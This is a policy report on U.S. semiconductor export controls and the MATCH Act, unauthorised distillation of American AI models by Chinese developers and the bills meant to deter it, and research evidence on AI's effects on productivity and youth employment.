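A chip factory starts with a wafer, a polished disc of silicon usually 300 millimetres across, and builds circuits on it layer by layer. A deposition machine covers the wafer with a thin film, and another machine coats the film with a chemical that reacts to light. A lithography machine uses lenses or mirrors to project a shrunken image of the circuit pattern onto the coating. The factory washes away the parts of the coating that the light has changed, and an etching machine cuts the pattern into the film underneath. Inspection machines look for defects and check that each layer lines up with the one below to within a few nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). The factory repeats these steps dozens of times over several months, then cuts the wafer into separate dies.

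Lithography largely determines how small the circuits can be. The narrowest line a machine can print in one exposure is roughly k × λ / NA, where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the machine can focus, and k is a factor of about 0.3 that depends on the factory's methods.

The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nanometres and put a layer of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises NA to 1.35. These immersion machines can print lines about 43 nanometres wide. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only ASML sells, use light of 13.5 nanometres, and with an NA of 0.33 they can print lines about 12 nanometres wide. They are much harder to build. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum with mirrors instead of lenses, and it makes the light by firing a laser at tiny drops of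 molten tin.

A factory without EUV can split a dense pattern into several sparser ones and print them one after another with a DUV machine. Capstone's *The US’ Unprecedented Threat to Foreign Semiconductor Firms* describes how Chinese factories use this method, called multi-patterning, to make advanced chips. Multi-patterning takes more steps and costs more, and it ruins more chips because the patterns can be misaligned at each extra exposure. State support helps SMIC, Huawei's main manufacturer, bear costs that most chipmakers would not accept.

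ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China, which Feith credits to American coordination with the Dutch government since 2019. Governments were slower to restrict DUV machines because they are an older technology that factories everywhere use to make ordinary chips for cars and appliances. The Netherlands began limiting exports of some DUV machines only in 2023 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). By then Chinese factories already owned many of them.

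China is also trying to build its own EUV machine. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, which included former ASML engineers, had built a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML took about 18 years to get from its first prototype in 2001 to commercial chips, but a team copying a proven design could be quicker. Flynn cited the report and told the committee that China was using DUV equipment to help with this work, and that it had bought the equipment legally from American allies.

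### What a machine is worth

Feith puts machines first because a chip gives China computing power today, while a machine lets it produce chips for years. Machines would also reduce China's dependence on America and its allies and help it compete with them as a chip producer.

By a rough calculation, one immersion machine could do the immersion lithography for 875,000 AI chips a year, more than half of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. This assumes that the machine makes 200 exposures an hour for 7,000 hours a year and that each wafer needs 40 of them, which comes to 35,000 wafers a year. It also assumes that each wafer yields 25 chips like Huawei's Ascend 950, which would mean that about a third of the dies work.

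If a handful of lithography machines could print all of Huawei's AI chips, China probably owns enough already, even though phone makers and other customers compete for their capacity. That weakens the case for controls that cover only new lithography machines. The supply of usable chips also depends on how many are defective and on high-bandwidth memory, which Huawei is short of. Controls could therefore do more by making it harder for China to maintain the machines it has, or to buy the equipment it needs to make memory.

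### The gap between American and allied rules

U.S. rules bar American toolmakers from servicing machines in Chinese factories that make advanced chips. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* reports that Japan and the Netherlands still let their companies do this, even for models the companies can no longer sell there. Flynn complained that allied companies can sell equipment even to firms on the Entity List. This equipment includes deposition, inspection and DUV lithography machines.

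If BIS stops Lam Research from selling an etching machine to a listed Chinese factory, Tokyo Electron can take the sale and the years of service work that follow. Senator Ricketts said in Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act* that this arrangement "puts American companies last".

American companies have still done a lot of business in China. The House Select Committee on China reported in 2025 that Chinese companies had bought $38 billion of equipment from the five big toolmakers in 2024, 66% more than in 2022, when the main American controls began. Feith said that American firms were using loopholes, such as exporting from plants outside the United States. Stricter allied rules would not close those loopholes.

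China's share of ASML's sales has since fallen. It was nearly a third in 2025, and ASML expected it to be about 20% in 2026, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). That is still a lot of business for the Dutch government to give up at Washington's request.

Many controls apply to individual factories, which leaves another gap. A company can buy a machine for a plant that makes older chips and later move it to one that makes advanced chips. Sponsors of the MATCH Act want to prevent this by restricting whole companies, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology*.

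### What the MATCH Act would do

The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) would require the Commerce and State Departments to list the machines that China cannot replace. A machine would qualify if China and the other restricted countries could not make enough to meet 75% of their own demand for it, or if their version was not good enough. A Chinese machine would count as good enough if an advanced chipmaker elsewhere would be just as willing to use it as the market leader's.

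The list would automatically include every DUV immersion machine and the tools that make through-silicon vias, the vertical connections between the stacked chips in high-bandwidth memory. The bill could therefore prolong Huawei's memory shortage.

Any sale of a listed machine to a buyer in China would need a licence, which Commerce would have to refuse. Existing foreign-owned factories in China would be exempt. A stricter rule would apply to Chinese factories that make advanced chips, every factory belonging to certain companies, and all Chinese toolmakers. They could not buy any equipment or parts covered by American export law, even unlisted ones, and foreign engineers could not service their machines. Cutting off Chinese toolmakers is important because they too rely on foreign components.

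American officials would have 150 days to persuade allies to adopt equivalent rules, with one possible extension of 90 days. If a country refused, Commerce would have to apply American controls to its companies' machines.

Washington would do this through the foreign direct product rule, which already lets it control Nvidia chips made in Taiwan because the factories there use American technology. The bill would also cover foreign machines with any American content, although the usual threshold for goods going to China is 25%. An ASML immersion machine would be covered because ASML's subsidiary Cymer makes light sources for such machines in California. Even a machine with no American parts would be covered if it contained chips made with American tools, which nearly all chips are.

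ASML would then need an American licence to sell an immersion machine to SMIC, whatever the Dutch government had decided. If it sold one without a licence, the United States could fine it, seize assets or cut it off from American technology, according to ChinaTalk. Commerce could also forbid Cymer to supply light sources for machines going to China. BIS could already do much of this, but it has given the Netherlands and Japan exemptions and time to catch up, a choice the bill would take away.

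The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) is milder than the Senate version in several ways, though ChinaTalk considers the House and Senate versions identical in substance. The House Foreign Affairs Committee took up this text on 22 April and amended it further before approving the bill.

| | Senate bill as introduced | House substitute text |
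|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to align | 150 days | 240 days |
| Possible extension | 90 days | 60 days |
| Licences to sell listed machines | Commerce refuses | Commerce normally refuses |
| Licences to service machines in restricted factories | Commerce refuses | Commerce can decide |
| Companies singled out | SMIC, the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, Huawei, Hua Hong | SMIC, CXMT and YMTC, if American controls already restricted them |
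| Expiry | None | After five years |

The House text would still cover Huawei, because it applies to any Chinese-owned factory in China that makes advanced chips. But Hua Hong, which mostly makes older chips, could keep buying machines for its ordinary plants. According to Faisal, the version that negotiators prepared for the yearly defence bill in December combined the Senate's 150-day deadline with a softer rule on servicing. ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China but would not face an outright ban. The effect would depend on how readily Commerce gave permission, and the administration had already changed its mind about chip licences several times.

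### Objections from allies and toolmakers

The Dutch government's main objection is that each country should set its own export rules. Its foreign ministry called measures reaching across borders "unacceptable between partners", as Stanciuc reported in November. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, said the bill went too far and would hurt European industry, according to Stan (2026), in *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*. Maroš Šefčovič, the European Union's trade commissioner, said allies should agree on such restrictions through consultation, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026), which notes that the bill could also affect the Japanese companies Canon, Nikon and Tokyo Electron.

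Under the bill, allies can negotiate only how they restrict sales. ASML would lose about the same amount of business whether or not the Netherlands agreed, so the Dutch government would mainly be choosing whether its own officials or American ones enforced the rules. The 150-day deadline is also short. The Netherlands agreed in January 2023 to restrict some DUV machines, and its rules took effect about seven months later, in September, which would only just have met the House's 240-day deadline.

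ChinaTalk compares the dispute with one in 1982, when President Reagan tried to stop European companies from working on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments ordered the companies to carry on, and Reagan gave way within months. But Reagan had hardly consulted them, whereas Washington has been negotiating over chipmaking machines for years. The Netherlands and Japan have also accepted some American jurisdiction over their companies' machines, to catch smugglers in other countries. They would find it harder to defy the United States than European governments did in 1982, because their toolmakers depend on American parts and customers.

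The Dutch newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad estimated that the bill put up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). ASML's annual revenue is roughly $40 billion to $45 billion, and China's share, a fifth, is $8 billion to $9 billion. The upper estimate therefore seems to include nearly all of the company's sales in China, though the bill would let it keep supplying existing foreign-owned factories there.

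Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, argued more broadly in October that limits on sales would only push Chinese rivals to develop their own tools faster. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but he may be right about some machines. ChinaTalk judges that Chinese etching and deposition machines are already at or near the standard required for advanced chips. A ban on foreign machines would give Chinese toolmakers more customers, as the ban on Nvidia's chips did for Huawei.

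Lithography is different because China has no comparable machine, and a guaranteed market does not by itself solve the engineering problems. The bill roughly reflects this difference by testing whether China can replace a machine. But the Senate version applies the test as of the day the bill becomes law and has no expiry date, so controls could continue after Chinese machines had caught up. The controls would then cost American and allied companies sales without denying China much.

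### Whether China could maintain its machines

Supporters expect the limits on servicing to have the largest effect. Lithography and etching machines run day and night, and manufacturers keep engineers at customers' factories to calibrate them and replace worn parts. FDD Action (2026), a Washington group that backs the bill, argued that ending this work could make Huawei's existing machines obsolete within a few years. Some experts told ChinaTalk that the machines would stop working within a year.

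That probably overestimates how much China depends on foreign staff. Most of the engineers who maintain ASML's and Tokyo Electron's machines in China are local. If their employers had to withdraw, Chinese factories could hire them, probably at higher pay. The engineers would lose software updates and access to specialists from headquarters, but they already know the routine work.

Parts would be harder to replace. The lasers in DUV machines wear out, and new ones usually come from Cymer or Gigaphoton. According to ChinaTalk, the bill is unclear about whether these suppliers could still deliver. The Senate text seems to cover Cymer fairly clearly, since it applies to components as well as machines, but enforcing it against Gigaphoton, a Japanese company, might take a determined administration. A Chinese firm, RSLaser, also makes light sources, and unauthorised dealers already sell copies of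 many parts. China's factories would probably keep running, but with machines that break down more often and print less accurately. Because multi-patterning needs very precise alignment, even a small loss of accuracy could ruin many more chips.

Flynn and Feith both wanted controls that allies shared. Flynn did not mention the MATCH Act in his testimony, and it is unclear from his principles whether ITI should support it. The bill would give ITI's members the equal treatment they want, but it would also put technical details into law and threaten allies with unilateral action, and Flynn warned against both. Feith accepted threatening unilateral action as a last resort. Their difference matters only if diplomacy fails, and Feith told the committee that the administration's talks with allies had not yet produced results.

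### American factories and foreign foundries

The Chip EQUIP Act, another of the six bills that Feith recommended, would help ensure that American factories built with federal subsidies do not rely on equipment from China or other "foreign entities of concern". Feith called this a basic protection for the supply chain. The immediate effect would probably be small, because the most advanced factories already prefer American, Dutch and Japanese machines. The act could matter more later if Chinese toolmakers began to offer good machines at low prices and American factories came to depend on them for parts and repairs.

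Feith also raised the gap McGuire suspected in the rules for foundries, companies such as TSMC and Samsung that make chips for others. A Chinese designer that could order chips from TSMC would benefit from TSMC's EUV machines without importing one.

A January 2025 rule meant to prevent this makes foundries presume that an advanced chip is a restricted AI chip unless a trusted designer or packaging company shows otherwise. Feith told the committee only that there "may be" a loophole, and named no company that had used it. He asked Congress to include the question in its oversight of BIS, which has since tightened the rule. The MATCH Act would not help, because it restricts machines and factories in China, not the orders Chinese companies place abroad.

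## Training Chinese models on the answers of American ones

A Chinese developer can benefit from American computing power without buying or renting a chip. It can train its own model on the answers of an American one, a technique called distillation. Controls on chips and machines do not directly cover this. Kevin Wolf, a former assistant secretary of commerce for export administration, told Fortune (2026) that querying a model over the internet is not exporting it.

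### How distillation works

Suppose a developer wants a small model to solve mathematics problems. It sends 10,000 problems to a strong model and keeps the worked solutions that have correct answers. It then trains the small model to produce those solutions from the problems. Researchers call the strong model the teacher and the small one the student. The student never receives the teacher's parameters, but it is trained on the steps of each solution as well as the answer. Human experts would take far longer to write that many solutions.

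In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further on answers from OpenAI's o1 model. They selected about 5,000 answers and translated them with another OpenAI model, which gave them 10,750 training examples. The case comes from a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, published on AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method appeals to developers short of computing power because they can reuse the answer to one expensive query many times.

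Distillation is not illegal in itself. AI companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions for customers. The dispute is over distilling another company's models without permission. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the training of competing models on their models' answers, and Anthropic does not sell access to its Claude models in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad.

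Feith told the committee that unauthorised distillation was "the mass IP theft of the AI age", and Flynn also described it as stealing the work of American laboratories. It is less clear than they suggested whether breaking a company's terms of service amounts to intellectual property theft. CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* points out that American AI companies also trained their models on other people's writing, largely without asking, and face lawsuits over it.

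### The accusations and the replies

In February 2026 OpenAI wrote to members of the House Select Committee on China that it had seen signs that DeepSeek was still trying to distil American models, according to Defense One (2026). The same month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts between them. Anthropic made its largest accusation in a letter to Scott and Warren dated 10 June, the day before the hearing. Freifeld (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* that the letter accused operators linked to Alibaba of using almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June.

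| Company accused by Anthropic | Date of accusation | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February 2026 | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot | February 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | February 2026 | Over 13 million |
| Alibaba | June 2026 | Over 28.8 million |

The Alibaba figure works out to about 640,000 exchanges a day. But the number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much a company gained. DeepSeek accounted for less than 1% of the February total, yet it collected 30 times as many answers as the Shanghai researchers had used. Anthropic said it had identified the three laboratories from technical records and, in some cases, from what other companies had seen. It described this evidence but did not publish the records, so outsiders cannot check it.

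In a memo of 23 April signed by Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the White House also accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" through tens of thousands of proxy accounts. It promised to share information with American AI companies, work with them on defences and "explore" ways to hold foreign actors accountable, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026).

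Feith complained that the administration had recognised the problem but done nothing to counter it, and asked whether it would stop at "name and shame". Even that phrase overstated what the administration had done by June, because the memo had named no company. The State Department had reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, but Anthropic and OpenAI had done most of the public naming.

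The government named companies more freely after the hearing. On 22 July Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3, but did not say how the government knew. On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models since at least late 2024. Gizmodo's *U.S. Agencies Issue Stern Rebuke of China-Based AI Companies Over Alleged Distillation* quotes the agencies as saying this was "likely with Chinese government awareness".

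By mid-October the government had put no company on the Entity List over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026). A listing might not stop the practice, because it makes chips harder to buy but does not block queries to American models. Z.AI had been on the list since January 2025 for other reasons, and the agencies still accused it of distillation.

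The accused companies have said little. Alibaba did not immediately answer Reuters about Anthropic's letter, and Moonshot did not reply to CyberScoop before it published its report. The Chinese embassy called the April accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. In July, a spokesperson for the Chinese Ministry of Commerce said the American claims lacked evidence and applied a double standard, because many American companies had distilled Chinese models too (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026).

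The ministry had a point about evidence, at least in Kratsios's case, but it did not address the alleged fraudulent accounts. Its argument that Chinese models come out too soon after American ones for distillation to explain their quality is less convincing. Anthropic said that MiniMax redirected nearly half of its queries to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. Chinese officials were somewhat more flexible in private. At a meeting in Chengdu in July, they defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but they made no firm commitment.

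### How much ability passes to the student

Early research suggested that models trained on another model's answers mostly learned to imitate its style. In 2023, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human judges rated the models' answers highly, but in tests the models came little or no closer to matching ChatGPT on tasks that the training examples did not cover well.

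Distillation works better when the teacher model's output includes its reasoning. In January 2025 DeepSeek trained a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on about 800,000 examples prepared with its much larger R1 model. The student model solved 72.6% of the problems from a difficult American mathematics competition, close to R1's 79.8%. DeepSeek also trained the same starting model by large-scale trial and error, without R1's answers. That version solved 47%. Distillation can therefore pass on most of a teacher's ability in a skill where a computer can check the answers, and it can do better than training a model of that size independently.

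But the Qwen model already had broad knowledge from Alibaba's earlier, expensive training, and distillation did not make it better than the model whose answers it was trained on. The alleged Chinese campaigns also produced little text compared with what a large model needs. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If each exchange attributed to Alibaba produced 1,000 tokens, the total would be about 29 billion, or 0.2% of that amount. At 10,000 tokens each, it would be about 2%. Answers on this scale are most useful late in training, to teach particular skills. Anthropic said the three laboratories it named in February had mostly sought reasoning, coding and the use of software tools.

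The same reasoning applies to Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and came out on 16 July. According to CyberScoop, Fable had recently been released when Kratsios made his accusation, so Moonshot had probably done most of K3's training before it could use Fable, although Fable's answers may have improved the final model. Even the April memo, as quoted by Asia Times, said that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original".

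Accounts differ on how much distillation has helped Chinese companies close the gap with American ones. An American official told Reuters that Washington considered distillation the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Reports from November 2026 fit the second view better. Z.AI delayed GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters that it had planned to release that month. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites an anonymous source who attributed the delay partly to stronger American safeguards against distillation. Distillation apparently mattered a good deal to Z.AI, but on 23 November the company released GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, and said a new design let it match models about three or four times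 its size. Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost access to computing power abroad. Both companies still needed chips and original engineering.

Anthropic argues that chip controls also limit distillation, because a company needs advanced chips to do it at scale. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses of distillation and has long supported export controls, but its argument is sound. A developer needs chips to train the student model, and several of the most effective methods also require running the student many times.

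### The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) would give the State Department 180 days to identify foreign actors that carry out "model extraction attacks" or supply the fraudulent accounts. The Commerce Department would report the findings to Congress a month later and update them every year for three years. The State Department would also publish a list of attackers. Two Michigan Republicans, Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar, introduced the bill in the House on 15 April, and the Foreign Affairs Committee approved it a week later.

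The bill defines an attack as extracting a closed American model's abilities, without its owner's permission, to develop or improve another model. The user must also have bypassed access controls, used false or unauthorised credentials, or broken terms of service that forbid such training.

Feith said the bill would provide for sharing threat information with American model owners. As introduced, it explicitly provides only a confidential channel for owners to report attacks to the Commerce Department. Just Security presumes that information would flow both ways in practice, which the April memo had already promised.

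The penalties are mostly optional. The president could freeze an attacker's American assets but would not have to, and Just Security argues that this discretion would give him something to bargain with. BIS and other agencies would have to vote on whether to add attackers, and companies at least half owned by them, to the Entity List. Read literally, though, the introduced text requires this vote only for attacks after the first assessment. A company that stopped distilling American models before then could avoid the vote but could still face sanctions.

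Flynn wanted Congress to act, but only after consulting industry and limiting the bill carefully. The bill's broad definition covers any foreign person who carries out an attack, wherever they live, and the AI companies' own terms of service help determine what counts as an attack. A Canadian student who trained a small model on Claude's answers could technically be covered, although the State Department would have little reason to pursue the case. Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, supports the bill but wants changes that would protect legitimate research.

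American cloud companies would also have to check more carefully whether their customers had ties to listed laboratories, and sanctions could cause trouble for American firms that have built products on Chinese open-weight models. Congress could reduce the burden on cloud companies, and most of the risk to researchers, by limiting the bill to large campaigns that use false identities, which would still cover everything Anthropic has alleged.

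Scott had named no bill in his opening statement, but in August he, Bill Hagerty of Tennessee and the Democrats Andy Kim and Catherine Cortez Masto introduced a similar Senate bill, the BLADE Act. It would also expose foreign attackers and authorise export controls and financial sanctions against them, according to the Office of Senator Hagerty's *Hagerty, Colleagues Introduce the Blocking Large-Scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act* (2026).

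### Sharing information about attacks

When one AI company discovers a network of fraudulent accounts, a quick warning could help its competitors find the same network. But competitors that exchange information risk breaking antitrust law. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that has done some of this sharing. Bloomberg reported in April that they shared little about distillation because they were unsure what the law allowed. According to Just Security, narrow exchanges of security information would probably be legal, but cautious company lawyers will hold them back without clearer guidance.

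Flynn wanted to apply lessons from cybersecurity, where Congress had dealt with a similar problem. In 2014 the antitrust agencies said their rules should not prevent companies from sharing information about cyber threats. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 then gave companies legal protection for sharing signs of an attack, software weaknesses or defensive measures. The act lapsed in October 2025 before Congress revived it temporarily. Flynn asked for a long-term renewal before the latest extension ran out on 30 September 2026.

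Renewal alone would not settle the matter for distillation, which can look like ordinary use of a paid service and need not involve breaking into a computer. On 23 July Banks and Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced a bill that comes close to what Flynn had asked for. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026), from Schiff's office, says the bill would give AI developers an "affirmative defense". A company accused of breaking antitrust law could defend itself by showing that it had worked with competitors in good faith, and only on a security risk the bill covers. This is weaker than immunity, because the company might still have to prove its case in court.

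Flynn saw the executive order of 2 June as a way for AI developers, the government and trusted partners to prepare for models with strong hacking abilities. The order's voluntary reviews happen before a model is released, so they could reveal dangerous abilities but would not stop anyone from distilling the model afterwards. That Friday, in a separate memorandum, Trump told the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and protect leading American models from theft, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*.

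On 12 June, the day after the hearing, the administration went beyond voluntary measures when the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. Officials feared that military intelligence in China and elsewhere could use the models. Anthropic responded by disabling access to both worldwide. This shut out foreign distillers, but it also shut out every other user, which no company could sustain for long.

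Just Security acknowledges that the public record does not show how much any particular Chinese laboratory depends on distillation. The extra money Flynn wanted for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation could help provide that evidence. With the companies' cooperation, the center could compare a suspected copy with the American original and examine the query records.

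## Jobs, wages and the promised gains in productivity

At the June hearing, Scott said AI should strengthen American workers and not make them "feel replaceable", according to the Senate Banking Committee's text of his remarks. He also expected small businesses' savings from AI to lower prices. Warren acknowledged that nobody knew AI's long-term effect on employment, but wanted to start taxing AI to help workers before any job losses. Myers West argued in *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record* that the AI industry's idea of success depends on displacing workers and devaluing their jobs, so workers could suffer even if every AI company prospered.

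Most of the evidence came from Rinehart. He thought the public debate had gone beyond the research, which found large gains on individual tasks but much smaller ones for companies, and little effect on the labour market except perhaps for young people.

### Faster tasks and more productive companies

Rinehart began with studies that compared people who had an AI tool with people who did not.

| Who took part | Published | Result with AI |
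|---|---|---|
| 5,179 customer-support agents | 2023 | 14% more problems solved per hour, about 34% more for novices |
| 453 college-educated workers doing writing tasks | 2023 | About 40% less time, 18% higher quality |
| Developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third company | 2024 | About 26% more tasks completed |
| 16 experienced software developers | 2025 | 19% more time per task |
| 137 law students | 2026 | 50% to 130% higher productivity on five of six kinds of task |

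Less skilled people usually gained the most, and experts sometimes gained nothing. The 16 developers believed that AI had made them 20% faster, but it had slowed them down, so surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them may be unreliable. In another experiment, people using AI completed 12% more of the business tasks that suited it, but on a harder management problem they were 19% less likely to reach the right answer.

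These results are now mostly out of date. The management experiment dates from 2023, and even the law students, whose results appeared in 2026, used an early reasoning model. None of the experiments tested the AI agents that companies were using by 2026, which can carry out long tasks with little supervision. The newer evidence comes mainly from payrolls, unemployment surveys and job advertisements, and it measures what happened to workers rather than how well they did a task.

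Faster work doesn't necessarily make a company more productive. An employee who finishes a report an hour early may have to wait for a manager to approve it, or may spend the hour on something less useful. Danish researchers surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations at 7,000 workplaces in late 2023 and 2024. They linked the answers to employment records, then compared changes in pay and employment at employers with different chatbot policies. Rinehart reports that they found "precise zeros" in every occupation, meaning the data could rule out large effects in either direction. The average time saving was 2.8%, about an hour in a 37-hour week, and little of its value reached workers' pay.

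The Danish researchers later found that AI had changed how people divided their time between tasks, but had still not changed their employment, hours or earnings. That update appears in *What is really happening to jobs?*, a July 2026 review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research. The original surveys predate the wide use of agents, so they are better evidence about chatbots than about the systems companies had when the senators met.

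Rinehart's most favourable result for companies came from a European Investment Bank working paper on more than 12,000 firms in the European Union and the United States. The researchers estimated that AI raised labour productivity by 4%. Firms that adopted it did not cut jobs, and their workers' wages rose. To estimate the productivity effect, the researchers predicted European firms' adoption from that of similar American firms, because well-run firms may adopt AI sooner, which would make a simple comparison of firms with and without it misleading. But the method works only if whatever leads American firms to adopt AI has no other effect on the productivity of their European counterparts, which is hard to guarantee in industries growing quickly on both continents.

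The gains went to medium and large firms. The smallest firms showed no statistically significant improvement, which weakens Scott's argument. His figure of 20% matches the Census Bureau's estimate of the share of all American firms that use AI, but firms that use AI don't necessarily save money with it. If a fifth of small businesses did get the full 4% gain, wages were half their costs and they passed on all their savings, their prices would fall by about 2%. Average prices across all small businesses would fall by about 0.4%, or $4 on $1,000 of purchases, and would not keep falling by that amount each year.

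Scott's example of a cheaper mortgage has a similar limit. If AI cut a lender's costs by $2,000 on a $300,000 loan and the lender passed on the saving, the family would save about as much as a quarter-point cut in its interest rate would save it in under three years. That would be worth having, but it would do little to lower house prices.

Companies have often gained less from AI than they hoped. Nearly 40% of companies in a June 2026 survey by the consulting firm Bain said AI had cut costs significantly less than they expected, according to Myers West. In a survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, 80% of executives said AI had not yet changed their headcount or improved productivity.

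Rinehart expected this kind of delay. American manufacturers began to adopt electric power in the 1890s, but it did not overtake steam until about 1920, because the largest gains came only after owners redesigned their factories around it. The European Investment Bank's researchers found something comparable with AI, where an extra percentage point of spending on training increased the productivity effect by 5.9%, and an extra point on software by 2.4%. But the comparison with electricity may exaggerate the delay, because a company can start using a new model over the internet on the day of its release, although reorganising the work around it still takes time.

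Higher productivity can increase or reduce the number of people a company employs. *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* (Chandar and Klein Teeselink, 2026) separates a firm-wide productivity effect from changes in the tasks that particular kinds of worker do. If AI lets eight support agents handle the calls that ten used to, a company needs two fewer. If lower prices then bring in 25% more calls, it needs all ten again. The SIEPR review cites a study in which companies that adopted AI increased employment by 10% over the next two years. This may reflect the productivity effect, though growing companies are also more likely to buy new software.

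### Whether AI is costing young people jobs

Rinehart considered "Canaries in the Coal Mine?", by three Stanford researchers, arguably the strongest study of AI's effect on people starting their careers. The paper used records from the payroll processor ADP. In the version he cited, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, fell by 6% between late 2022 and July 2025, while employment of older workers rose by between 6% and 9%.

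The gap has since grown. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) extended the data to June 2026 and divided occupations into five groups by exposure to AI. In the two most exposed groups, employment of people aged 22 to 25 had fallen by about 11% since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. In the other three, it had grown by about 10%. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three groups (89 compared with 110, if both started at 100).

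By the same measure, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Earlier versions of the paper gave 13% and then 16%, but those figures came from a statistical model that adjusted for changes at individual firms, so they are not part of the series that ends at 19%.

Most of the change came from employers hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. It was concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to automate tasks, and experienced workers had no comparable gap. The researchers did not find widespread job losses. Total employment in their sample rose by about 6% after November 2022, and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

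Rinehart contrasted this study with the work of Ryan Nunn at the Budget Lab, a research centre at Yale. In May 2026 Nunn examined the individual records behind the government's monthly employment reports and found "no strong evidence of impacts as of yet". The lab had earlier studied how quickly the mix of occupations was changing, and a 2025 Brookings article described a broadly stable labour market in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. A Budget Lab analysis on 14 October 2026 again found no clear link between AI and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

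Both groups could be right. Nunn reasoned that if AI were displacing many people, they would eventually turn up in new occupations. But a graduate who can't get a first job as a programmer has no previous occupation to switch from. The affected group is also small. If people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations make up about 3% of the workforce, a 19% shortfall among them would reduce total employment by well under 1%, and by less if some found other work. The government's survey includes too few people of that age in each kind of occupation to measure such a change reliably.

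### How to decide which jobs are exposed

To study whether exposed jobs are disappearing, researchers must first decide which jobs are exposed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use one measure based on GPT-4's ratings of how susceptible an occupation's tasks are to a language model, and another based on the tasks people bring to Anthropic's Claude. In an analysis for Brookings, the economist Jed Kolko notes that several clerical occupations rank high on potential exposure but low on current use. If employers cut clerical jobs because of older office software, a study based on potential exposure could make AI appear responsible, while a study based on use might show no effect.

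Rinehart told senators that this choice often explains why the Stanford and Yale findings differ, but he probably overstated its importance. The Stanford researchers found the gap with several measures, and Kolko describes a study of national survey data whose more reassuring result also held across measures. The age group and the source of the data seem to matter more. In the passage Rinehart quoted, Kolko raises a different problem. Exposed occupations also differ from others in their over-hiring during the pandemic, suitability for remote work and reliance on immigrants.

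Google economists blamed interest rates, Fortune (2026) reported. The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and two papers that SIEPR cites found that hiring in exposed occupations started to weaken between those two events. When the Stanford researchers controlled for interest rates and other influences, the fall in young people's employment was not notable until 2024. This suggests that something other than AI caused much of the early decline. But the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked. "Whatever it is," Brynjolfsson told Fortune, "it's not going away." Higher rates also do not obviously explain why the gap is concentrated among young people in jobs that AI automates.

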